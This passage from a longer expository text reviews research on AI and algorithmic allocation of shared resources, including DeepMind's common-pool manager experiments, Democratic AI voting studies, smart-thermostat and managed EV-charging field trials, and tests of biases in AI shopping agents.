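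If records make up $6 of the $15 that accumulates each month and learned patterns make up the other $9, transferring only the records leaves $9 a month to rebuild, and switching is worthwhile until month 26 instead of month 16. A capable new agent might further reduce the cost of rebuilding by working out the patterns in an afternoon from two years of orders and calendars. Carmen could also ask the old agent to write down everything it knows about the family before she cancels it, but she would then have to check whether the list was complete.

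## Experiments in which an AI divides shared money

Models of dependence and lock-in have to assume how people respond to a system that allocates for them, but experiments can observe the response, at least on a small scale. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of Google DeepMind experiments in which a software "manager" controlled a pool of points that online groups of four strangers depended on.

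The pool starts at 200 points and can never hold more. In each round the manager hands out some or all of it, and each player decides how much of their share to return and earns the rest. Every returned point grows to 1.4 points. A pool that falls to zero never recovers. The main experiments lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know how many there would be.

A manager that hands out all 200 points needs about 143 back, because 143 × 1.4 is roughly 200. The group can therefore keep about 29% of every offer indefinitely. A player who keeps more gets ahead at the others' expense, and if everyone does so, the pool shrinks. Fisheries and shared batteries have the same *common-pool* problem.

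### Equal, proportional and mixed shares

The researchers first tried rules they had written themselves. The *equal* rule gives each player a quarter of the pool. The *proportional* rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round, and the *mixed* rule averages the two. One formula covers all three:

share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (own return ÷ total returns)

Here R is the size of the pool, and w is 1 for the equal rule, 0 for the proportional rule and 0.5 for the mixed rule. Suppose that the pool holds 200 points and that the players returned 30, 20, 10 and 0 in the previous round:

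| Returned last round | Equal share | Mixed share | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

(The pool can be this full only if the manager held some of it back earlier. If it had handed out everything, returns of 60 would have left 84 points, and every share would be smaller in proportion.)

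The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people's shares, divided by the number of people times the total. Under the proportional rule, the six gaps add up to 333, so the coefficient is 333 ÷ (4 × 200), or about 0.42. It would be 0 if the shares were equal and 0.75 if one of the four people had everything.

The rules also differ in what a player gains by returning a point. If the manager hands out the whole pool each time and the pool is below its ceiling, a returned point adds 1.4 points to the next round. The player who returned it gets a quarter of that, or 0.35, under the equal rule and 0.875 under the mixed rule, both less than she gave up. Only the proportional rule gives her the full 1.4. But that rule also permanently excludes a player who returns nothing in a single round, because she then receives nothing and has nothing to return.

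### How the AI manager learned, and what it did

The AI manager learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well. This takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues trained the manager on simulated players. To build these, they recorded 537 games with human groups and trained neural networks to predict what a person would return, given the latest offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool. The manager's score was the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds, so equality and popularity did not count towards it.

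In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 under each manager:

| Manager | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four | Gini of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | 55% (or 36%) | just over 0.2 |

The uncertain figure is more likely to be 55% of all games than 36%. The paper gives 55% "of these", apparently meaning the games that lasted, which would be 36% of all games. But 26 of the 40 games lasted (65%), and no whole number of games is 55% of 26, whereas 22 is exactly 55% of 40.

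Players under the AI manager kept about 150% more in total than players under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The equal and mixed rules had low Gini figures because most of their pools collapsed and left everyone with little.

When the pool was full, the AI manager divided it fairly evenly. When the pool ran low, it favoured players who returned more and cut off those who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, before readmitting them with a larger offer. Its offers predicted players' returns in the same round better than players' past returns predicted its offers, so it seems to have encouraged people to cooperate as well as reacting to what they did. In longer simulated games, its pools lasted 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one, though individual games varied enormously.

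### A simpler rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues then tried to capture this behaviour in a rule they could explain. They kept the same formula but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 points w is 0.32, at 180 it is 0.10, and at 150 it is almost zero. A player who returned nothing in the previous round would get 50 points from a full pool, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180, and less than a tenth of a point from a pool of 150. Players could return only whole points, so with a pool of 150 she would be unable to return anything.

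In the second experiment, this simple rule and the AI manager both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no clear difference between them. The simple rule divided earnings more equally than the other two. For the third experiment, the researchers retrained the AI on a larger set of games and tested it against the simple rule, with 80 groups under each. Groups under the retrained AI earned somewhat more, but their earnings were less equal.

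Players in the third experiment clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may be for having an explanation, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told the AI's players only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. But a neural network's policy is hard to explain, so the simple rule would probably keep this advantage outside the laboratory.

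A fourth experiment tested whether the AI's success depended on players being inexperienced. Eighty groups each played three games, half under the retrained AI and half under the proportional rule. This time, players under the proportional rule also learned that keeping 29% was sustainable. Surplus grew from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule.

The simple rule matters for lock-in as well as fairness because people can use it without the AI that found it. Thirty homes with a shared battery could put the formula in a spreadsheet, debate the exponent, and keep using it after changing supplier. Koster and colleagues want machine learning to inform human policymakers instead of replacing them.

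### Training on votes instead of earnings

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind project that trained an AI to win votes. In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players could pay coins into a fund, which grew by 60%, and a referee divided the proceeds. Each group tried two referees for ten rounds each, then voted on which to keep for a few more paid rounds.

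Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. A "libertarian" referee returns each player's own contribution with its growth, which is 8 coins for the rich player and 3.2 for each of the others. A "liberal egalitarian" referee divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins each player gave, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. Under this last split, the rich player loses half of what she put in and has good reason to stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone.

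The AI's policy was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It won 66% of votes against the equal split, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting wealth was most unequal. It also won 62% of votes against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote. The voters didn't know which referee was human.

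Learning from human behaviour seems to have been important. The researchers trained another version on simulated players who maximised their own returns. When endowments were unequal, this version paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Fifty-seven per cent of participants preferred the version that had learned from human behaviour.

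An AI trained to maximise total earnings can favour a different rule from one trained to win votes. In an invented case, rule A pays four players £6, £6, £6 and £2, and rule B pays them £5, £5, £5 and £15. Rule A wins the vote by three to one, though rule B pays out £30 in total against £20. The vote doesn't reflect how much the fourth player loses under rule A. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this problem as the "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's target. Agnes would need them, because she has one vote in a household of four. Total earnings, on the other hand, don't reflect how the money is shared. The retrained manager of 2025 earned its groups more than the simple rule did, but less equally and with less approval.

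The choice of target also affects the risk of paternalism. A system that maximises welfare uses its designers' measure of what is good for people, and may keep a rule that people dislike because it leaves them better off by that measure. A system that maximises votes lets people judge for themselves. In Democratic AI, though, the voters during training were simulated, and their choices depended on their payouts relative to their starting coins. Real people voted only on finished rules and couldn't propose their own.

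*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, accepts that voting alone is a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. The researchers also warn that people may behave strategically to influence the result if they know software is learning from them. They don't consider such systems ready for real policy.

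### Is it paternalistic to cut someone off?

Temporary exclusion doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition for paternalism, that the interference is only for the person's own good, because the AI manager's score counted all four players' earnings. An excluded player might eventually gain from a healthier pool, but so would the other three. Mill would have treated her conduct, like the extravagant father's, as harmful to other people.

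"Punishment" is a closer fit, but "incentive" is probably the best word for both the first experiment and the simple rule. Koster and colleagues write of sanctions and penalties, the manager did respond to what players had done, and someone who sits out four rounds may well feel punished. But punishment usually means blaming someone for breaking a known rule. In the first experiment, nobody had told the players that returning nothing was an offence, and the software withheld money because doing so had raised the total in training. Under the simple rule, players knew the terms in advance, so a small share was more like a condition of a deal.

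The label matters less than the protections that go with it. People who face a penalty can normally expect notice, a proportionate penalty and a chance to explain themselves. Players in the game mostly didn't need a hearing, since anyone offered at least one point could return something. A real system often can't distinguish a person who won't contribute from one who can't. If one of the thirty homes sends no power to the shared battery because its equipment has failed, its record looks the same as a free rider's. Being excluded for three rounds cost players pennies, but three evenings without power could kill someone who relies on an oxygen machine.

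Defaults interfere less than exclusion, but they may not work for long when people share a common pool. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) found in *From self-interest to collective action* that a default of taking little only temporarily reduced what people took. A default of taking a lot increased it, and that effect lasted longer but also faded.

### Choosing an algorithm and liking its decisions

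The voters in *Democratic AI* judged referees without knowing whether they were human or AI. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm before seeing any decision. Nearly all of the 212 participants were students, and 20 of them served as the human deciders. The other 192 earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), counting zeros (effort) and solving a puzzle (talent). The researchers then paired these players and asked each one whether a human stranger or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random.

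The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Fear of human bias doesn't seem to be the reason. In some sessions, the human decider knew which of two paintings each player preferred, and even a trivial preference like that can lead people to favour their own side. Participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time in those sessions and 63% in the others.

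Participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction, after the analysis controlled for the final division of tokens. Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Decisions that followed no recognisable principle, such as splitting the tokens one player had earned by effort while letting the other keep a coin-toss win, lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points and perceived fairness by about 1.4. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and humans 3%, because the algorithm drew a decision separately for each kind of token. A better-designed algorithm could avoid them, but the quarter-point gap would probably remain.

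Participants who got the kind of decider they had asked for were no more satisfied than those who didn't. Participants in extra sessions with no choice were about as satisfied as those who had one. Choosing a system in advance is therefore weak evidence that someone will approve of what it does. Carmen, for example, may have gladly picked the family's agent and still resent what it does with the $200 pot. The result also shows a limit of satisfaction scores, which would not reflect the loss of a choice that Mill thought valuable in itself.

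It is unclear how far a preference among students extends to people with more at stake. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, a study of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan found that claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in deciding benefits. People may also like AI for reasons that have little to do with fairness to those affected. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech found that people delegated a real moral decision more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person.

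### People who review the AI's division

A human reviewer who can override a bad division could catch it, if the reviewer is willing to step in and good at judging when to. Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna studies whether reviewers are willing. *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025), in the AEA RCT Registry, describes his first experiment, which asked 300 Americans to review how a person or ChatGPT-4.1 had divided earnings between two workers. Reviewers saw the division but not whether the original inequality came from luck or from better work. They could pay a small fee to find out and change the division.

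*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), the AEA RCT Registry entry for a follow-up study, reports that reviewers in the first study were no more likely to overrule the AI than the human, and that they intervened about one time in three overall. In the follow-up, reviewers learn where the inequality came from, so they know whether a division conflicts with their own idea of fairness. They can then pay $0.30 to turn a $4–$0 split into $2 each, or the reverse. Paoli planned 2,400 decisions, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between human and AI. The entry, last updated on 27 August 2026, gives no results for the follow-up.

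Dores-Cruz and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people checked an algorithm's decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers didn't reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added more, and their politics influenced which mistakes they made. Clearer instructions and rewards for accuracy helped, but the reviewers still made more errors than the algorithm.

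These reviewers were judging strangers' claims, so the result is no reason to take away Agnes's power to override decisions about her own supper. It is more worrying for the county, where an official who can overrule the algorithm that sets care hours may leave its errors in place and introduce new ones.

### What the players could not do

The stakes in the 2025 games were tiny, with each point worth £0.008 and a full pool worth £1.60. Sessions lasted about 15 to 35 minutes, and the players were anonymous strangers from Britain and the United States. Neighbours who share a battery for ten years have reputations to protect and may know who is ill or out of work. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier without any manager, or could lead to grudges that a 40-round game would not reveal.

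Players also couldn't move to another pool or manager. They could only abandon the session, and Koster and colleagues excluded the games in which anyone did so, about 10% of the total. That is normal practice, and most of those people probably lost interest or got disconnected. But as a result, the experiments can't show whether people would leave an AI manager if they could, or how the manager would treat people who were free to leave.

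The players could not make their own rules, which is the biggest difference from the commons that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fishers at Alanya in Turkey who listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for starting places and moved one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. In the lasting commons she examined, most users could help change the rules, and those who monitored compliance were users or answered to them. Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences. The AI manager's short exclusions resemble those mild first penalties, but the other features were missing.

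Koster and colleagues deliberately gave players no means of organising themselves, because they wanted to know whether a manager could sustain the pool without it. They cite laboratory studies in which cooperation rose once people could talk, vote to exclude free riders or sign contracts. The AI therefore outperformed three simple rules among players who lacked their usual ways of cooperating, and the experiment does not show that it would outperform a group that governs itself. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that laboratory groups that could talk and agree on their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

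The missing comparison would cost little to run. Researchers could give some groups of four a chat box and let them set w by vote, give others the AI manager, and have a third set use the AI for ten rounds and then vote on whether to keep it. The two approaches can also be combined, since residents have already helped to design a food allocation rule that software then applied.

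## Field experiments with automated heating and cooling at home

People can override an automated thermostat at home in seconds, unlike the players in the DeepMind games, who couldn't reverse the manager's decisions. The thermostat also logs every override.

A thermostat rations energy for everyone in a house by controlling when the household pays for heating or cooling and how far the temperature may drift in between. Researchers can choose at random who gets one, then compare months of meter readings and logs without relying on anyone's memory. But most of these devices are not AI agents. They follow simple rules, comparing a sensor reading with a target and a clock, and some also adjust the target for electricity prices. They do not divide a budget between needs such as groceries and care. Experiments with them therefore provide good evidence about how people use overrides and defaults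 at home, but much weaker evidence about how people would treat an agent that runs the whole budget.

### Overriding your own schedule

The working paper *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports two field experiments in California. Recruiters signed up 1,385 households in public places such as malls, markets and festivals. A random half were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of those homes ended up with one. Users could program a weekly schedule and change the temperature from a phone. To encourage them to save energy, the device showed how their settings compared with those of similar households, and when they temporarily chose a temperature that used less energy, it asked whether to make the change permanent.

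In 18 months of meter readings, the thermostats had almost no effect on energy use. They cut electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.7%, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4% on gas. The gas result rules out the predicted saving, but the electricity result is less precise and is consistent with a saving of up to about 4%.

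Logs from 372 of the homes, covering July 2012 to January 2013, suggest a reason. Nearly everyone programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and typical schedules were close to what the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, which used more energy.

Brandon and colleagues looked for a link between the overrides and the missing savings. They grouped the Northern California homes by how people used the device and compared each group's gas use with that of homes that had received no offer. Homes with more scheduled temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas, and the top tenth used about 19% less. The tenth that overrode most often used about 32% more. However, homes that overrode less than the median showed no clear saving, and the researchers found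 no similar pattern for electricity.

The researchers warn against reading these comparisons as causal, because they grouped the homes by what people did after the thermostat arrived. A family that programs its heating carefully may also wear thick jumpers, and one that keeps turning the heating up may have a new baby or draughty windows. Such differences seem to matter in this study. A leftover group, which included the homes that never got the thermostat, used about 12% more gas than the comparison homes, and a thermostat can't raise gas use in a house where nobody installed it. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the thermostats failed to deliver the promised gas savings. The overrides are a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it.

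These overrides are also weak evidence that people resist being managed, because the households had set the schedules themselves. Someone who turned up the heating was changing her own earlier instruction, as Carmen did when she released money for Theo's school trip. A few households set the heating to about 55 °F (13 °C) every morning and turned it up when they got home, probably because they knew when they would leave but not when they would return, so these overrides weren't even a change of mind. An engineer who counts every override as a mistake assumes that saving gas matters more than being warm, but the occupant is better placed to judge that.

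### Letting software respond to prices

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied software that changes the temperatures people have chosen. Most households in Ontario pay the highest price for electricity between 11 am and 5 pm on summer weekdays. The thermostat company Ecobee released a feature that cools the home before the price rises, then lets it warm to between 1 and 4 °F above the usual setting. Users can set the feature's strength from 1 (off) to 5, and the default is 4.

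The study covered 2,133 thermostats whose owners had used them for at least a year and had agreed to share their data. In August 2019, Ecobee invited a random 1,319 of these owners to install the update that contained the feature. About 80% did so, but to use the feature, owners also had to provide their electricity supplier and tariff, and only 367 did. The owners didn't know they were in an experiment.

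Air conditioners in the invited homes ran for 1.73 fewer minutes per peak hour on average. The invitation led only about 24% of those homes to use the feature, so dividing 1.73 by 0.24 gives a cut of just over seven minutes for each home that used it. Air conditioners in the comparison homes ran for about eight and a quarter minutes per peak hour, so the feature removed about 88% of peak cooling, though the margin of error allows for a cut as small as 60%. The division also assumes that the invitation worked only through the price feature. The update contained four other features that may account for some of the cut, although the cut did coincide with the expensive hours.

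Blonz and colleagues estimate that each home saved between C$0.22 and C$0.29 a day, or about C$20 to C$27 over a summer. To set against this, they measured discomfort. They treated each owner's usual July setting as the preferred temperature and took a reading every five minutes:

discomfort in an hour = average gap between actual and preferred temperature if a sensor detected motion, and 0 if it didn't

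If the owner prefers 72 °F, an hour at 74 °F counts as 2 degrees when somebody is moving about and as zero when the house is empty.

On this measure, the feature added only about 0.2 °F of discomfort to the average peak hour. Discomfort didn't measurably increase in the two-thirds of homes where people were out for more of the day, but in the third where somebody was usually in, it rose by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 °F between 7 am and 7 pm, and by up to about 1 °F at peak times. All the homes saved about the same amount of electricity.

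Blonz and colleagues call this a "win-win" for most customers, which is fair when the house is empty. In Carmen's house, though, Joel would see the saving on his bill while Agnes, who is home all day, would feel the heat. Saving about 25 cents a day in exchange for half a degree may be worthwhile for someone who chooses it for herself, but Joel could choose it for his mother by accepting a prompt on his phone. The sensor would show that somebody was in the warm room but not who, and if Agnes napped for the whole hour, it might record no discomfort.

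### Why the override rates differ

Owners in Ontario overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, while the Californians did so 1.7 times a day. The two studies differed in many ways:

| | Brandon and colleagues | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–13 | Summers of 2018 and 2019 |
| What the device did | Followed the household's own schedule | Raised the household's setting when electricity was expensive |
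| Electricity price | For over 90% of homes, rose with total use | Changed with the time of day |
| Comparison homes | Kept their old thermostats | Had the same smart thermostats but no invitation |
| Main measure | Electricity and gas meters | Air conditioner running time |
| Overrides counted | All hours, heating and cooling | Weekdays from 11 am to 5 pm, cooling only |

Part of the gap comes from how the Ontario figure of 5% was calculated. It covers only six hours of the day and leaves out days when the thermostat was already on "hold", a manual setting, at 10 a.m. Thermostats were on hold about a third of the time before the invitations went out, so the figure excludes a lot of manual control.

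Differences in pricing explain some of the difference in savings. Californians whose rate depended on total use saved no money by moving their cooling from the afternoon to the morning, whereas the Ontario software could save money just by changing the timing.

The two groups also consented to different things. The Californians had volunteered for a free device, while the 367 Ontario owners had gone through several screens to let software adjust the temperature in their homes. Anyone who disliked the idea could have stopped at any screen, so the savings estimate applies to fairly willing users.

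The feature also raised the setting by only 1.7 °F on average, and homes took about three hours to become noticeably uncomfortable. The California heating schedules averaged 64 °F (18 °C), which many people would find chilly. One device was about seven years older than the other and may have been worse at keeping people comfortable. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the size of the change probably matters a great deal, because in the Ontario logs, discomfort climbed quickly just before people overrode their thermostats.

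### Do rare overrides mean that people accept the system?

Blonz and colleagues argue that their results do not just reflect "default bias", the tendency to stay with whatever is already set. Part of their case is convincing. More than three-quarters of the owners overrode their thermostats at least once, so most knew how. Doing so cancelled the price feature's effect on the temperature setting. If people can override it that easily and seldom do, they are probably not suffering much.

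The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how often these owners normally intervened before the invitations, not how they reacted to the new software. The most useful number would be the change in overrides among people who were at home and felt the extra heat, since people who were out had nothing to accept or reject.

An override also rejects the software's decision for only one afternoon, whereas the strength setting affects every later afternoon. Default bias should therefore appear mainly in the strength setting, where the evidence points the other way. By late January 2020, 72% of 1,151 households still had the strength they started with, and the average was just under the default of 4. Only 76 households had turned the software off after set-up, although another 100 had chosen 1 at the start. Of the 318 that changed their setting, 45% made it stronger, which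 Blonz and colleagues interpret as a sign that experience had made them more willing to give up control.

That may be true of those households, but we can't conclude much from it about the 72%. Many of the 1,151 had never activated the price feature, and Ontario homes don't need air conditioning from October to January, so most people had little reason to reconsider. Sunstein would normally want every option left open, as this scale does, but we can't infer that people have considered an option just because it is available.

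A better test would randomly assign the default. Suppose Ecobee started half of its users at 4 and half at 2. If people were choosing the strength they wanted, the two groups should end up with similar settings. If 72% of each group kept the default and everyone else moved to 3, the averages would be 3.72 and 2.28. Most of the original gap would remain, and the company's default would largely determine how warm people's homes became.

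### When the utility can switch off the override

In 2022, some customers of the utility Xcel Energy in Colorado lost their usual ability to override its control of their thermostats. They had joined AC Rewards, a programme that let Xcel adjust their thermostats on the hottest days in return for $100 on joining and $25 a year, according to Boston 25 News. One Tuesday, when it was about 90 °F (32 °C) outside, they found their thermostats locked because of an "energy emergency". Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes a member who could normally override the message but was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (26 °C). Others reported temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C) at home. Xcel blamed a power outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning, according to Newser's *On a Hot Day, Utility Takes Control of Thermostats*.

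Xcel confirmed that the lock affected 22,000 customers. Boston 25 News gives the same number for the programme's whole membership, so the figure probably includes people who were out or didn't try to change the temperature. Those 22,000 are less than 2% of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in the state. The lock was the first in the programme's six years.

Xcel replied that customers had chosen to take part. They had agreed to let the company adjust their thermostats, but whether they knowingly agreed to a lock depends on how clearly the terms mentioned one. After six summers without a lock, many would reasonably have expected the override to keep working. Xcel used the lock to protect the power supply, not the members themselves, so it wasn't paternalistic. It may have been justified if the alternative was a blackout. But people most need an override on the hottest day, which is also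 when a utility has most reason to disable it. For a healthy adult, the rebate may be worth a few warm hours, but for someone of Agnes's age, 88 °F indoors can be dangerous. Dozens of complaints on social media can't show how the other members felt or how many later left.

Programmes that manage car charging now advertise that customers can override it. ACEEE's *Utility-Managed EV Charging Can Lower Electric Rates* (2026) quotes a director at WeaveGrid, a company that works with utilities, who finds it helpful to stress that customers "can override managed charging schedules at any time". It is unclear from the quotation whether "any time" includes emergencies like the one in Colorado, when some customers could not override their thermostats.

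### Few drivers join, and few leave

*Managed charging* means that software decides when a parked electric car draws power, which can prevent all the cars on a street from charging at once. Studies of it often rely on volunteers. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an experiment with 202 participants, recruited by advertising to a population of 600,000. Studies of volunteers can test whether the software works, but they can't measure how many people would want it.

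Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, measured demand directly. With Peninsula Clean Energy, a non-profit electricity supplier near San Francisco, they randomly assigned 12,174 households with electric cars to different offers or to comparison groups. Drivers who joined could set in the app when the car had to be ready, and could opt out each time they plugged in at home. Of the households offered no monthly payment, 1.0% joined, compared with 4.6% of those offered $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill.

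Peninsula Clean Energy's *EV Managed Charging Pilot Final Report* gives a higher figure, 10.6% at $40. Burlig and colleagues left out homes with solar panels, but including them raises their figure only to 6.2%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. By either figure, roughly nine in ten households or more turned the money down or ignored the offer. Privacy can't be the only reason, because an offer that tracked charging without controlling it attracted about twice as many households as managed charging did when neither came with a monthly payment.

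Only five of about 124 households actively dropped out, but this does not necessarily show approval. About a fifth of the members never let the software manage a single charge, and they still received their monthly payment. Some people, then, stay enrolled because they can easily ignore the system. The low enrolment is just as hard to interpret, because people who do nothing stay out, and some of them may never have read the email.

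A British trial found a similar pattern with a tariff that lets an AI algorithm schedule electric car charging. *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tariff cut demand at peak times by 42% and that there were few overrides. More than half of the households never overrode the schedule and 85% stayed for 12 months, according to Transport + Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025). People could leave, as 15% did. Burlig and colleagues note that enrolment was about as low as in their own study, so those who stayed were again an unusually willing group. EV Fleet World adds that users are unlikely to leave well-designed default options. If so, the low number of overrides partly reflects the default rather than approval.

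Because so few people volunteer, Burlig and colleagues suggest that regulators could require owners to register powerful home chargers and then enrol them automatically. In their simulation, where a quarter of homes add such a charger, managing 4.6% of them prevents overloads on only 9% of local power lines even if the software works perfectly, so a utility might want automatic enrolment.

Automatic enrolment would probably bring in far more drivers, including some who would never have agreed to it, such as a nurse who may be called to work at any hour. She would rely on her right to refuse the software's help each time she plugs in her car. Burlig and colleagues expect stricter rules to discourage people from joining a voluntary programme, so a utility that needs volunteers has a reason to keep that right. With automatic enrolment, the utility would not depend on volunteers and could remove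 the right without discouraging anyone from joining.

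## Tests of AI agents that shop and divide goods

An AI agent that fills a grocery basket makes dozens of choices, and its mistakes are harder to notice than a badly set thermostat. If it buys the second-best toothpaste, the family will probably never know. Controlled tests can reveal such mistakes because researchers can show an agent the same shelf thousands of times and change one detail at a time.

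### What sways an agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three AI models to pick one product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

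They summarised the choices with a formula like Milli and colleagues', in which a product's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(its score). The score adds up weights for the product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies a product's odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The table shows what four changes would do to a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last row is calculated from the published weights.

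| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27% | 24% | 14% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 did the shopping, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. In a simpler test with a clear right answer, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the higher-rated product about 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%.

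People also favour the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people and 17 models the same 50 pairs of products. Viewing order, ratings, prices and nudges such as "best seller" each shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, and shifted some agents' choices by more than 90. A strong response isn't always a fault, since an ideal shopper would always buy the cheaper of two equally good kettles, but the order in which the kettles appeared shouldn't affect that choice.

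Newer models choose more consistently, but they differ in what they buy. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels. Five small models took the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The more capable models responded reliably to price and quality but weighed them very differently. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

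Kireyev also estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point guest rating when a room costs about $250. The figure was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for Mini and $500 for Nano, the smallest version. Published estimates for human travellers range from $0 to about $61. The comparison is rough, because no people did the same tasks and the dollar figures depend on the prompt. For example, Phi-4 Mini's figure fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason before answering. But the ranking of models was fairly stable, so a family that switches to a cheaper version of its agent may end up in more expensive hotels.

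Position may matter less when the options are easy to compare. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), every model tested nearly always took the first option when prices were equal, but for the price-sensitive models, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price. That is far below the doubling in the mock shop, probably because products there differed in several ways at once.

### Choosing for one particular person

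What a typical person buys is a poor guide to what a particular person wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well an agent can learn one person's preferences. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Each then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs, and its picks could determine the participant's bonus.

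The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent given written instructions 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem was largely that people struggled to put their preferences into words. Even the better agent got more than three of the 13 choices wrong on average, though no agent could score perfectly because people are inconsistent about lotteries.

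When participants had to choose which agent to rely on, they picked the better one no more often than chance. The results were similar with GPT-5.4. Carmen may therefore misjudge whether her careful note on the family's tastes helps the agent more than last month's receipts do. The agent's own earlier choices may also have shaped those receipts, a problem the lotteries didn't have.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found a similar gap in shopping. Agents modelled on real shoppers closely matched the shoppers' decisions on whether to buy, but tended to choose different products. For example, one shopper picked an LG monitor, and the agent modelled on that shopper picked an MSI.

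### Knowing when to ask

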